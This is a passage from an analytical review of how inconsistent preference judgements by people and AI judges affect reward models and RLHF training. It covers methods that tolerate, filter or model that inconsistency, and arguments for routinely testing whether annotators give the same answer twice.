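Inconsistency may still be a useful warning that a judge disagrees with people. In Gupta and Kumar's study, Mistral-Small had the most cycles, and its ranking of the eight summarising systems was almost unrelated to the human one. But the judge with the fewest cycles, Llama-3.1-70B, did not agree with people most closely. GPT-4o-mini had nearly twice Llama's cycle rate, yet it ordered 24 of the 28 pairs of systems as people did, compared with 22 for Llama.

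## What inconsistent judgements do to a trained model

Only some of the errors in inconsistent judgements cancel out over thousands of comparisons, as a few lines of arithmetic can show. Developers often accept such judgements because they expect random errors to cancel out.

### When errors average out

Suppose annotators would choose the better of two answers with probability *p* if they always clicked as they meant to. Each click goes astray with probability *e*, whichever answer they meant to pick. The better answer's share of the recorded clicks is then:

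*recorded share = e + (1 − 2e) × p*

If *e* is below 50%, the recorded share is above 50% whenever *p* is. With enough clicks, errors of this kind never change which answer scores higher, but they shrink the score gaps. The table shows the effect at an error rate of 15%.

| Score gap without errors | Better answer's share without errors | Share with errors | Score gap that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
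| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 1.64 |

Large gaps between answers shrink most, because no answer can get more than 85% of the clicks. A reward model trained on this data would still rank a dangerous answer below a mediocre one, but it would understate how much worse the dangerous answer is.

Errors also make each click less informative. The number of clicks needed to identify the better answer grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the error rate. An error rate of 15% doubles the number, 30% multiplies it by six, and 40% by 25. Most datasets have only one click per pair, so the reward model has to average out errors across different prompts, for example by learning from many pairs that accurate answers tend to win. This works only if the errors don't follow a pattern that the model can also learn.

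A preference for longer answers is one such pattern. Suppose annotators hurry through 30% of their comparisons, and the better answer wins 70% of the careful ones. The table shows how often the better answer wins overall.

| What hurried annotators do | Better answer is shorter | Better answer is longer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click at random | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Pick the longer answer | 49% | 79% | 64% |

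Both rows have the same overall error rate. But if hurried annotators pick the longer answer, a worse answer narrowly wins whenever it is longer, and collecting more judgements only makes that result more certain.

### Flipping labels on purpose

To measure the effect of random errors, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, the public Anthropic dataset used in the choice-blindness experiment. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on these versions of the dataset and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

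The "reward signal" in this experiment is the average margin by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. It halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, changed much less. For the smaller model, the losses were:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
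|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The halving is less alarming than it sounds, because the formula above implies a similar result. Flipping labels at rate *e* multiplies small gaps by 1 − 2*e*, so they halve at a rate of 25%, which lies between the two results. Larger gaps halve at lower rates. The figure for the larger model is rough, because there was no test between 30% and 50%.

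Accuracy fell more than it seems. The smaller model lost 17.4 points and fell to chance (50%), so it must have started at about 67%. With 30% of the preferences flipped, it had already lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

A developer who saw an accuracy of 66% instead of 67% would have little reason to suspect that one label in ten was wrong. Statistical tests can detect flipped labels at that rate, but they require a reference model trained on clean labels, which a developer doesn't normally have. Much larger errors have gone unnoticed in practice. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, but people found it only months after release, when they inspected the data by hand.

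Random flips can also strengthen a bias that the annotators' errors didn't cause. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Perhaps the scores depend more on simple features when the labels give weaker evidence about quality. Wu reports a further rise to 0.39 at 50% flips, but that figure is a rank correlation. On the measure used for the other two figures, the correlation fell to 0.15.

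### Why other researchers call reward models robust

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They flipped labels in four datasets, trained reward models with up to 7 billion parameters on them, and found performance largely unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy.

Those percentages look high partly because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model whose best accuracy is 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing at random. Both experiments used HH-RLHF, and their results on it agree well. With 30% of the labels flipped, Wu's smaller model kept about 93% of its accuracy, and Shen and colleagues' four models kept 79% to 93%.

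Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels, which is another way of describing Wu's shrinking margins. The two experiments therefore agree about what random flips do, although Shen's mainly counted how often the right answer scored higher and Wu's emphasised by how much.

Smaller margins can make a model better calibrated. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was overconfident, and the flips partly corrected this.

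Wu suggests that larger reward models may tolerate more errors, but the earlier results give little support for this. On HH-RLHF, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept the smallest share of its accuracy. Its chat version kept the largest share, but it had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF.

### Errors on close pairs

Real annotators make most of their mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Wu therefore also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, based on the margin between the two answers. Flipping the labels with the largest margins left the reward signal mostly intact, but flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it.

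Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. When pairs are labelled correctly, training does adjust the scores more if the model is unsure. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gives the rejected answer, which is 0.5 when it is undecided and 0.1 when it gives the chosen answer a 90% chance. But if someone flips the label of that second pair, the adjustment becomes proportional to 0.9, in the wrong direction. Flipping clear pairs should therefore do more harm than flipping close ones, so the result is puzzling and needs replication.

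The experiment also introduces more errors than confused annotators would. Someone who can't tell two answers apart picks the worse one about half the time, but Wu reversed every label in the group.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulated this more realistically by comparing three kinds of error: random flips, mistakes that become more common as two answers get closer in quality, and choices based on an inaccurate reward model. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar damage. But none of them systematically favoured a particular feature, such as length, so the result may not hold for errors that do.

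### From scores to answers

Wu tested how flipped labels affect the answers a reward model selects. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and reward models trained on flipped labels picked the answer they scored highest, a method called best-of-n. A reward model trained on the original labels then graded the picks. Selection with the original labels improved the grade by 0.335 points. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and was effectively zero at 50%. Yet every reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

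The result at 50% was almost inevitable because those labels were random. The rising scores were also inevitable, since the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's own scores to check whether best-of-n is working.

The grader was trained on the same data as the other reward models, but without the flipped labels, and it agreed with the human labels on only about two thirds of test pairs. The experiment therefore measures how far selection drifts from what the original labels would have produced, which may differ from what people would prefer. It also favours the reward model trained without flips, because that model and the grader learned from the same labels.

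Gao and colleagues used DPO to train language models on noisy preferences for summarising and dialogue, and measured how often the trained model beat the starting model, using a much larger reward model as the standard. Below an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of error reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. This steeper drop is consistent with the number of clicks needed, which quadruples when the error rate rises from 30% to 40%.

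Training still helped at an error rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50%, but completely random preferences made the model worse than it was before training. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply for DPO and related methods as the share of flipped labels rose. A separate reward model's robustness to errors may therefore not carry over to DPO.

Shrunken score gaps also matter in RLHF with a penalty, where the size of a gap determines how strongly training favours the better answer. If errors halved every gap, a developer could compensate by halving the penalty. But errors shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so changing the penalty can't fully correct them all. At a 15% error rate, a penalty that restores a gap of 1 restores a gap of 4 to only 2.4.

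### How many real labels are wrong?

The flips in these experiments come on top of errors already in the data. Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators, and infers 10–15% noise in HH-RLHF. That estimate looks too low, because if both groups made independent random errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. Adding Wu's 16.3% flips would then bring the total error rate to about a third.

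*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy. If these were all random errors, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the labels, but Wu's smaller model matched about 67%. Either the estimate is too high, or some of the "errors" follow a pattern that a reward model can predict. We can learn little about such patterned errors from experiments that flip labels at random.

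### Leaving out the less consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues may have found a pattern of this kind in the harm ratings of PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, on the 100-point scale. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes aggregate judgements more permissive.

They had no repeated prompts to compare, so they sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random. A low ratio counts as consistent.

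But prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose the prompts in *PluriHarms* to range from benign to clearly harmful. An annotator who separates mild requests from severe ones may get a higher ratio than one who rates every request about privacy an 80. The ratio also varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, which suggests it depends heavily on the prompts.

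The limits of the scale could also contribute. If someone's ratings average 95, those ratings have little room to vary. Dividing by her overall variation corrects for this if the limit compresses all her ratings equally, but an upper limit affects ratings of severe themes most.

Suppose one person rates three prompts in a severe theme 50, 70 and 90, and three in a milder theme 10, 30 and 50. A stricter person would add 30 points to each but can't go above 100, so her ratings are 80, 100 and 100, and 40, 60 and 80. If we use the variance of all six ratings as the baseline, the ratios are as follows:

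| | Severe theme | Milder theme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stricter person | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The baseline corrects the average almost perfectly here, but not the individual themes. If there were more severe themes than mild ones, the stricter person would look more consistent even though both people rank the prompts nearly the same way. The ceiling could therefore explain part of the 13-point gap, though probably not all of it. Random answers could explain another part, since someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50 even on very harmful prompts.

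Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each of the dataset's 150 prompts and took the majority view. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the label of 17 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure is probably the sum of the two. Filtering alone would then flip 11.3%, and it removes half of the annotators, not just a few unreliable ones.

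The choice of prompts also makes flips more likely. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm, where a shift of a few points can move the average across the dividing line of 50. Their clear test cases would need a much larger shift to change label, since the harmful prompts averaged 92 and the benign ones 6.6.

Nobody has trained a model on the filtered ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would help. Stricter labels would probably make a model refuse more borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often. That would be an improvement only if the annotators who gave the stricter labels were right about such requests, and their consistency doesn't show that they were.

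## Training methods that tolerate or remove inconsistency

Leaving out inconsistent annotators assumes that they are the problem. Other training methods are based on different explanations of the inconsistency. Some treat cycles as real preferences, some treat them as random errors, and some attribute inconsistency to disagreement between evaluators. One line of work tries to change how evaluators answer. Most of these methods have reported better benchmark scores, but a method can raise scores for reasons unrelated to its explanation of the inconsistency.

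### If cycles are real: a game between two models

When evaluators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, no set of scores can represent their preferences. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use scores. As *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes it, developers first train a preference model, which reads two answers and predicts how likely an evaluator is to prefer one to the other. They then set up a game in which two language models answer the same prompt, and the goal of each is to give the answer that the preference model will favour. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps both models close to the starting model.

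The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which Raheja and Pochhi define as a model that no other model beats more than half the time. Leaving the penalty aside, a model that always gave A in the 70% cycle would lose to C 70% of the time. If it instead gave each answer a third of the time, it would win half the time against an opponent that always gave C, because it would win 30% of the time with A, 70% with B and 50% with C. The same holds against an opponent that always gives A or one that always gives B. Any other mix would lose to some opponent more than half the time. For example, if the model gave A half the time and B and C a quarter each, an opponent that always gave C would win 55% of the time.

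RLHF can produce the same mix only by luck, because it scores the three answers equally and so keeps the starting model's proportions. If that model gave A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, an opponent that always gave C would win 64% of the time.

The methods differ more when the cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, but B beats C and C beats A only 60% of the time. If evaluators judge each pair equally often, A wins 65% of its comparisons and Bradley–Terry ranks it first. At the Nash equilibrium, the model gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. A's high win rate against B helps little there, because the opponent rarely gives B. But a user who reads one answer isn't playing against an opponent, and it isn't obvious that C serves her better than A. Koriyama and Liang similarly worry that preparing for the worst possible opponent may be too pessimistic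 an aim for training.

The game can also help when the preferences contain no cycle. In Xing's example, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, yet Bradley–Terry ranks B first because B beats C so often. Without the penalty, the model always gives A at the Nash equilibrium.

Koriyama and Liang propose an alternative that starts with one answer and repeatedly replaces it. Each new answer comes from the starting model, with extra weight on answers that evaluators prefer to the current one. They prove that this method and Nash learning both give the same result as RLHF when the strength of each preference is a difference between two scores. Small departures from that pattern change both results in about the same way, and most of the change happens in the first two rounds. The cyclic part of the Chatbot Arena votes was small. If the same is true of preferences between single answers, replacing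 RLHF with a game-based method would make little difference on most prompts.

### Vectors in place of scores

A preference model that reads answers in pairs needs 190 readings to compare 20 answers with each other. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* needs only 20, because it reads each answer once and gives it a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, answer A gets the numbers *a₁* and *a₂*, and answer B gets *b₁* and *b₂*:

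*preference for A over B = a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁*

This comparison is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping A and B reverses its sign. It replaces the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the second number in each vector is always 1, the comparison is just *a₁* − *b₁*, an ordinary score gap. But the comparison can also produce a cycle. If three answers have vectors of length one that point 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next by 0.87, which gives it a 70% chance of being preferred.

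On cycles that the researchers built from existing ratings, the general preference model predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model got 50% to 63% right. The researchers compare the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing, but that model could have got at most 67% right, because a ranking of three answers can match at most two of the three choices in a cycle.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds an ordinary score gap to the vector comparison, so that one part of the model represents the ranking and the other represents cycles. Suppose that, in log odds, answer A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1. Averaging each answer's results, with a 0 for the comparison with itself, gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1. These scores predict that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. The remainder is a pure cycle, in which A does better against B than the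 scores predict, B does better against C, and C does better against A, each by 1.

The split helps when one answer beats several others that form a cycle among themselves. The best answer can get a high score, whereas a general preference model with vectors of any fixed length will fail on some patterns of this kind.

Both kinds of model have beaten Bradley–Terry on reward-model benchmarks. On RewardBench, the general preference model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, Gemma-2B, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one, Llama-3.1-8B. Its advantage nearly disappeared on the newer RewardBench 2, in tests reported in the split model's paper. The table gives the best version of each model.

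| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Split model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

These gains are weak evidence that cycles were the problem. RewardBench pairs one good answer with one bad answer, and RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can find the right answer among four. Neither task involves a cycle, so a model that gives each answer a single score could in principle get everything right.

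The differences on RewardBench 2 are also small enough to depend on details. The researchers highlight the questions with several equally good answers, where, with Llama, the split model scored 74.5% and Bradley–Terry 73.5%. All the reported figures for these questions are multiples of 1/102, so the split model appears to lead by one question. Removing a constraint on the length of the vectors raised one version of the split model from 70.67% to 71.25%, above the best result in the table.

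Chatbots trained for three rounds with the general preference model had higher win rates on AlpacaEval than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. But their answers were 17% to 65% longer, and after a correction for length, their win rates were lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Perhaps the general preference model, which is more flexible, was better at learning a preference for longer answers.

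The split model did better when its developers reduced the influence of the cyclic part early in training. With Gemma-2B as the preference model, this raised the peak length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 43% to 44.75%. Their schedule gives the cyclic part no weight in the first round and 42% of its full weight in the third, and gives the scores extra weight throughout. This result gives little reason to think that cycles held the missing information. The researchers also accept that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking, because its vectors should average to zero in theory but didn't in the trained model.

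A direct test would check whether these models predict cycles in people's choices that were not in their training data. The human data for this test are still missing.

### If cycles are random errors: removing judgements

Other researchers remove judgements until no cycles remain. Yu and colleagues designed their method, ELSPR, to clean the data used to train AI judges. It starts from the groups of answers that a judge's choices link in circular chains, and then takes two steps:

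1. It ranks the answers in each group by their number of wins. Answers with equal wins tie.
2. It keeps the original judgements that match this ranking and deletes the rest.

Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. All four answers belong to one circular group, with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. ELSPR therefore ties A with B and C with D, and ranks the first two above the others. The single odd choice, D over A, leads ELSPR to delete half the data: that comparison, plus A over B and C over D, which it now treats as ties.

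Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed the method in *Voting with the Graph* to remove as few choices as possible. It builds a ranking by placing answers one at a time. An answer that beats all the remaining ones takes the highest open place, and an answer that loses to all of them takes the lowest. If no answer does either, the one with the most wins minus losses takes the highest open place. The method then deletes every choice that contradicts the ranking and rewards each answer with its wins minus its losses among the remaining choices.

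In the example, A and B are tied at the start. If the method puts A first, it ranks the rest B, C, D and deletes only the choice of D over A. The rewards are then 2, 1, −1 and −2. If it puts B first, it has to delete two choices, and B gets the highest reward. An arbitrary tie-break therefore determines which answer the language model learns to favour.

The method assumes that a choice involved in many cycles is probably wrong. If a judge mistakenly picks the fifth-best answer over the best, that choice is likely to form a cycle with each of the three answers in between. But if the judge mixes up two neighbours in the ranking, there are no answers between them, so the mistake may not create any cycle. The filter then leaves it in place, even though judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

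ELSPR kept about 80% of the judgements. Deleting a random 20% instead made almost no difference to the share of answers in circular chains, so the drop that Yu and colleagues found didn't come from having less data. Still, a judge trained on data without circular chains should produce fewer of them, whether or not the deleted judgements were mistakes. Agreement with people is a better test, and it rose by the equivalent of only about four questions out of 650.

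Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested their method by training a language model, Qwen3-14B, and scoring it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| How the judge's choices became rewards | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Delete choices that contradict the ranking | 52.9 |
| HodgeRank, which fits scores to all the choices | 52.5 |
| Plain win rate | 51.6 |
| Delete choices at random to break cycles | 51.6 |
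| Reverse high-conflict choices instead of deleting them | 51.0 |

Each figure averages five training runs, and results varied by about one point from run to run. The lead over plain win rate falls just short of statistical significance by the usual test, and the lead over HodgeRank could easily be due to chance. HodgeRank deletes nothing, so much of the benefit may come from weighing all the choices together.

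The researchers see the poor result for reversal as evidence that cycles come from random uncertainty, but it could equally count against their diagnosis. If a high-conflict choice is usually an error, the opposite choice is usually right, so reversing it should help.

A filter also removes errors and real cycles without distinguishing between them. Some cycles survived order swaps and repeated questions in Xu, Ruis and colleagues' tests of AI judges, so at least part of what these filters delete is probably systematic. Asking the judge about the deleted pairs again, in varied wording, would test this more directly, because systematic cycles should mostly come back while random errors should often change.

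### If evaluators disagree: modelling groups

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025) assume that annotators belong to several types, each with its own scores. Even if every type fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the pooled choices generally don't. The researchers argue that a single model for everyone should maximise the average of the types' scores, and they show that standard training does not do this.

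In one example, everyone scores the first of two answers 0.5. The second gets 1 from 90% of people, who slightly prefer it, and −10 from the other 10%, who find it offensive. The first answer has the higher average, 0.5 against −0.1. But people choose the second about 56% of the time. DPO trains on those choices, which don't record how strongly the minority objects, so it favours the second answer.

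DPO's ranking of two answers can also depend on which other answers are in the data. In Shirali and colleagues' other example, half the people score two answers 6 and 1, and the other half score them 3 and 9. DPO favours the second answer, which has the higher average score. When a third answer is added that everyone scores 2 and nobody likes best, DPO ranks the first answer above the second, because the first beats the third more reliably.

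Developers could correct for this if they knew the annotators' types, but they can't infer them from single anonymous choices. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, C, A and half rank them A, C, B, or if everyone chooses at random. Collecting more of these choices wouldn't help a developer tell the three cases apart.

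*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) extends the problem to people who have no strict preference but must choose anyway. When the data are anonymous choices between two options, no statistical method can separate these forced answers from lasting differences between people. The paper also notes that lasting disagreement doesn't always reflect values that deserve respect, and that refusing to choose doesn't necessarily mean someone finds the options incomparable.

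In the simple example, linking two choices by the same person shows which pair of rankings people hold. If the rankings are ABC and CBA, everyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, whereas if they are BCA and ACB, everyone who picks A over B picks C over B. Raheja and Pochhi report a related proof that identifying hidden types requires rankings of at least three answers, which also link several choices to one person. Methods such as expectation-maximisation DPO use such links to model a mixture of annotator types.

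Shirali and colleagues show that even a little of this information helps. If each judgement comes with another by the same annotator, the researchers can partly correct DPO towards the average score. But even when every type of annotator judges every pair, a DPO-like method that is guaranteed to find the right answer with enough data can learn only from the pairs on which all types agree. Using the other pairs requires a separate reward model for each type, which takes more compute to train and more memory to store.

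Averaging scores also gives inconsistent people less influence. Under Bradley–Terry, a large score gap means that someone nearly always makes the same choice. Suppose two people feel equally strongly, but one clicks the wrong option 15% of the time. Her choices can't imply a gap of more than about 1.7, while the other person's gap can be far larger. The average would then partly reflect how careful each person is.

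A group model may predict choices better because it picks up one person's changing moods rather than differences between groups of people, especially if the data cover a short period. A developer could check by assigning annotators to groups based on one month's choices and testing whether those groups predict the next month's choices.

### If evaluators can change: fitting people to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead change how people answer, so that their choices fit the formula. In their driving game, they tried to get people to judge clips by one of two standards, the points a clip earned or the quality of the decisions in it. They tried training people, rewording the question, and displaying the relevant figure next to each clip. They then trained reward functions on the choices and checked how often these led to near-perfect play. The table compares each change with a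 control group.

| Change | Standard | Did choices fit it better? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Display the figure | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Points | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Train people | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch games | Decisions | No | Yes |
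| Reword the question | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Reword the question | Decisions | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the figure works only if the researchers know the true rewards, so it can't help in practice. The other changes are practical, but the researchers tested them on only nine or ten people per group. A better fit also didn't guarantee better learning. Training people to judge by points made their choices fit that standard more closely, yet the rewards learned from those choices got worse, which the researchers attribute to a weakness in learning from points alone. The reverse happened when people trained to judge decisions moved to a new game.

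Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider each clip's expected outcome. Instead, people shifted significantly towards judging the quality of decisions.

This approach may create the coherence it then relies on, just as telling annotators always to pick the longer answer would make their choices coherent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is a fair description of their experiments, because they taught everyone the game's rewards beforehand and could check what the system learned against those rewards.

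Chatbot answers have no known rewards to check against. If a developer trains annotators to put accuracy before friendliness, their choices will probably become more consistent. Some annotators may have wanted to judge that way all along, while others will be applying the developer's rule instead of their own view, but both groups would make the same choices. Such training is reasonable if the developer wants annotators to apply a rule, but the data no longer show what people prefer. To find that out, the developer would have to ask people without the training which of the finished models they like better.

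Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate data under different standards, instead of making everyone use one. For example, winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing it, but buying the ticket was a bad decision either way. An annotator who switches between judging outcomes and judging decisions without saying so will look inconsistent, but a system can learn from both kinds of judgment if each is labeled with the standard she used.

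## Should coherence tests be routine?

Every method that removes, models or corrects inconsistent judgements depends on an explanation of why they are inconsistent. Developers could check that explanation by testing their annotators, but they rarely do. Researchers disagree about how much such tests would help and whether people's preferences should be coherent at all.

### How often researchers test now

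In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing research for papers that report repeat agreement. They found 56 among more than 80,000, or less than 0.07%. That share makes the neglect look worse than it is, because most papers in the archive don't collect judgements that an annotator could repeat.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) provides figures for a fairer comparison. Of 500 papers drawn at random from leading conferences, 132 introduced new datasets. Of a separate 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 used people to create or check the data. If the same shares held across the archive, about 11,000 papers would have built datasets with human help, and 56 would be about one in 200 of them.

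This is a rough estimate. The archive includes older papers and smaller venues, and some of the 56 papers used annotators to evaluate systems rather than to build datasets. A keyword search also misses repeat tests that go by another name. Still, 52% of the dataset papers with human annotators reported how often annotators agreed with each other. Klie and colleagues list stability among the qualities a dataset needs, but the methods they counted don't include asking the same person a question twice.

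One research community, machine translation, did make the test routine. More than half of the 56 papers are about machine translation, including the published findings of an annual workshop, later a conference, for every year from 2009 to 2018.

Preference data seem to follow the general pattern. *TaP* (2025), which presents a way to generate preference data automatically, reports agreement on 300 prompts among people (close to 80%), between people and AI judges (up to 90%), and among AI judges (above 90%). None of these figures measures whether anyone would give the same answer again. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says no open model in 2026 comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The leading companies may run repeat tests in private, but outsiders can't tell.

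*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is an exception, and its small test shows how repeating questions helps to interpret other results. The reward model predicted people's strong preferences 72.8% of the time. When asked again, people made the same choice only 73.9% of the time, so even a perfect model would predict only about 85% of their choices. Because the test included only 46 repeats of strong preferences, the true limit could be from about 74% to 93%. A larger test would have shown whether the model had much room to improve.

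### What health researchers do

Health researchers face a similar problem when they ask people to choose between hypothetical treatments or services. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued its final guidance on patient preference studies for medical devices. According to The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown* (2026), the guidance recommends 12 qualities for these studies, including tests of logic and consistency, but submitting the studies is voluntary. ICH's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, a draft international guideline for drugs, has a section on quality checks and calls for researchers to specify their analysis in advance.

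Practice is less consistent than this suggests. *The application of discrete choice experiments eliciting young peoples' preferences for healthcare* reviewed 18 studies and found that 89% did not explicitly report whether the choices were valid, for example, whether people had understood the questions.

*Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* notes that health researchers also have no agreed way to handle inconsistent answers. It describes a survey of 12 choices, with one repeated to test consistency, and points out that a different answer the second time doesn't violate random utility theory, which treats choices as partly random.

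*Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* reports an Australian survey of 161 people, 77% of whom gave the same answer when a question was repeated. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis, partly because other researchers had warned that deleting people could remove valid preferences. Failing the repeat also doesn't necessarily mean that someone was less careful than the rest. If all 161 people had made errors at the same rate of 13%, about 23% would have failed a single repeat by chance.

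Even a choice that looks wrong may have a reason behind it. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of students in each profession chose a job that the researchers had designed to be inferior. The researchers kept these students in the analysis because they might have been following a legitimate rule of their own.

### The case for testing first

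Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers reflect actual preferences before deciding how to combine them. Much recent alignment research is about how to represent people who disagree, for instance by giving each group its own reward model. That effort is wasted if those people have no view. Developers can't detect this from an average alone, because an average of non-attitudes looks like any other.

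Their other main argument is that different causes need different remedies. A developer who mistakes a confusing question for a clash of values might build a personalised model when rewriting a sentence would have been enough. Ghafouri and colleagues would give partly consistent answers some weight and exclude or downweight those that fail every test, rather than judge each answer valid or invalid.

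Recruiting annotators carefully probably can't replace testing their coherence. In the PluriHarms harm ratings, annotators' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained little or none of the variation in their consistency. But the consistency measure depended so heavily on the prompts that it would have been hard to predict from anything about the annotators.

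The claim that validity comes before aggregation is too strong as a general rule. A repeat test measures reliability, which Klie and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for valid labels. When data are pooled, individual clicks don't strictly need to be reliable, because random errors average out. The claim is much stronger for errors that follow a pattern.

### Objections and replies

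The most obvious objection is cost, because money spent on repeats could buy new comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a small set of repeats provides useful information, though they don't know the minimum that would improve the data. The cost looks modest given how Lambert describes the industry. A typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, and developers expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. A few hundred repeats in the first week could reveal confusing instructions before most of the data arrive.

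A more technical objection is that developers could account for the inconsistency with a better statistical model, which would include a reliability parameter for each annotator and a difficulty parameter for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a single noise model can't properly handle answers that need different treatment. They add that inconsistency in PluriHarms leaned towards permissive ratings, although other features of the data could partly explain this.

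Models of annotator reliability need the data that coherence tests would supply. When each person compares each pair only once, a model usually estimates an annotator's reliability from how often she agrees with others, so someone with a consistent minority taste looks careless. Repeating the comparisons would show that she is consistent, so the tests and the models work best together. Few researchers use such models. Klie and colleagues found only three datasets whose creators reported using them.

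Many developers would object that their systems work well without coherence tests. This objection is serious where errors are random, because reward models tolerate fairly high rates of randomly flipped labels. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some inconsistencies are systematic, but accept that nobody knows how common these are or how much they affect trained models. The objection is weaker when developers measure success with the same kind of judgements they trained on, because this can exaggerate an improvement, as an experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggested.

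Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so clearer tasks and better screening may not be enough to solve the problem. Even if inattention were the main cause, a developer would need to repeat some questions to find out whether the screening had worked.

Preference data may become less important as developers rely more on automatic checks and on AI judges that apply written principles. Coherence tests add little where a program can check the answer. But an AI judge applying written principles still has to judge whether an answer is respectful or harmful, and its decision can change when the order of the answers is reversed. Ghafouri and colleagues add that developers still rely on human preferences for safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

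These replies justify routinely running a small test and publishing the results, but not excluding annotators who fail it, because no one has shown that excluding them improves models.

### Do people have reason to be more coherent?

According to a well-known argument, incoherent preferences are self-defeating. Someone who prefers flat A to B, B to C, and C to A would pay £10 to move from B to A, £10 to move from A to C, and £10 to move from C back to B. She would then be back in her original flat with £30 less.

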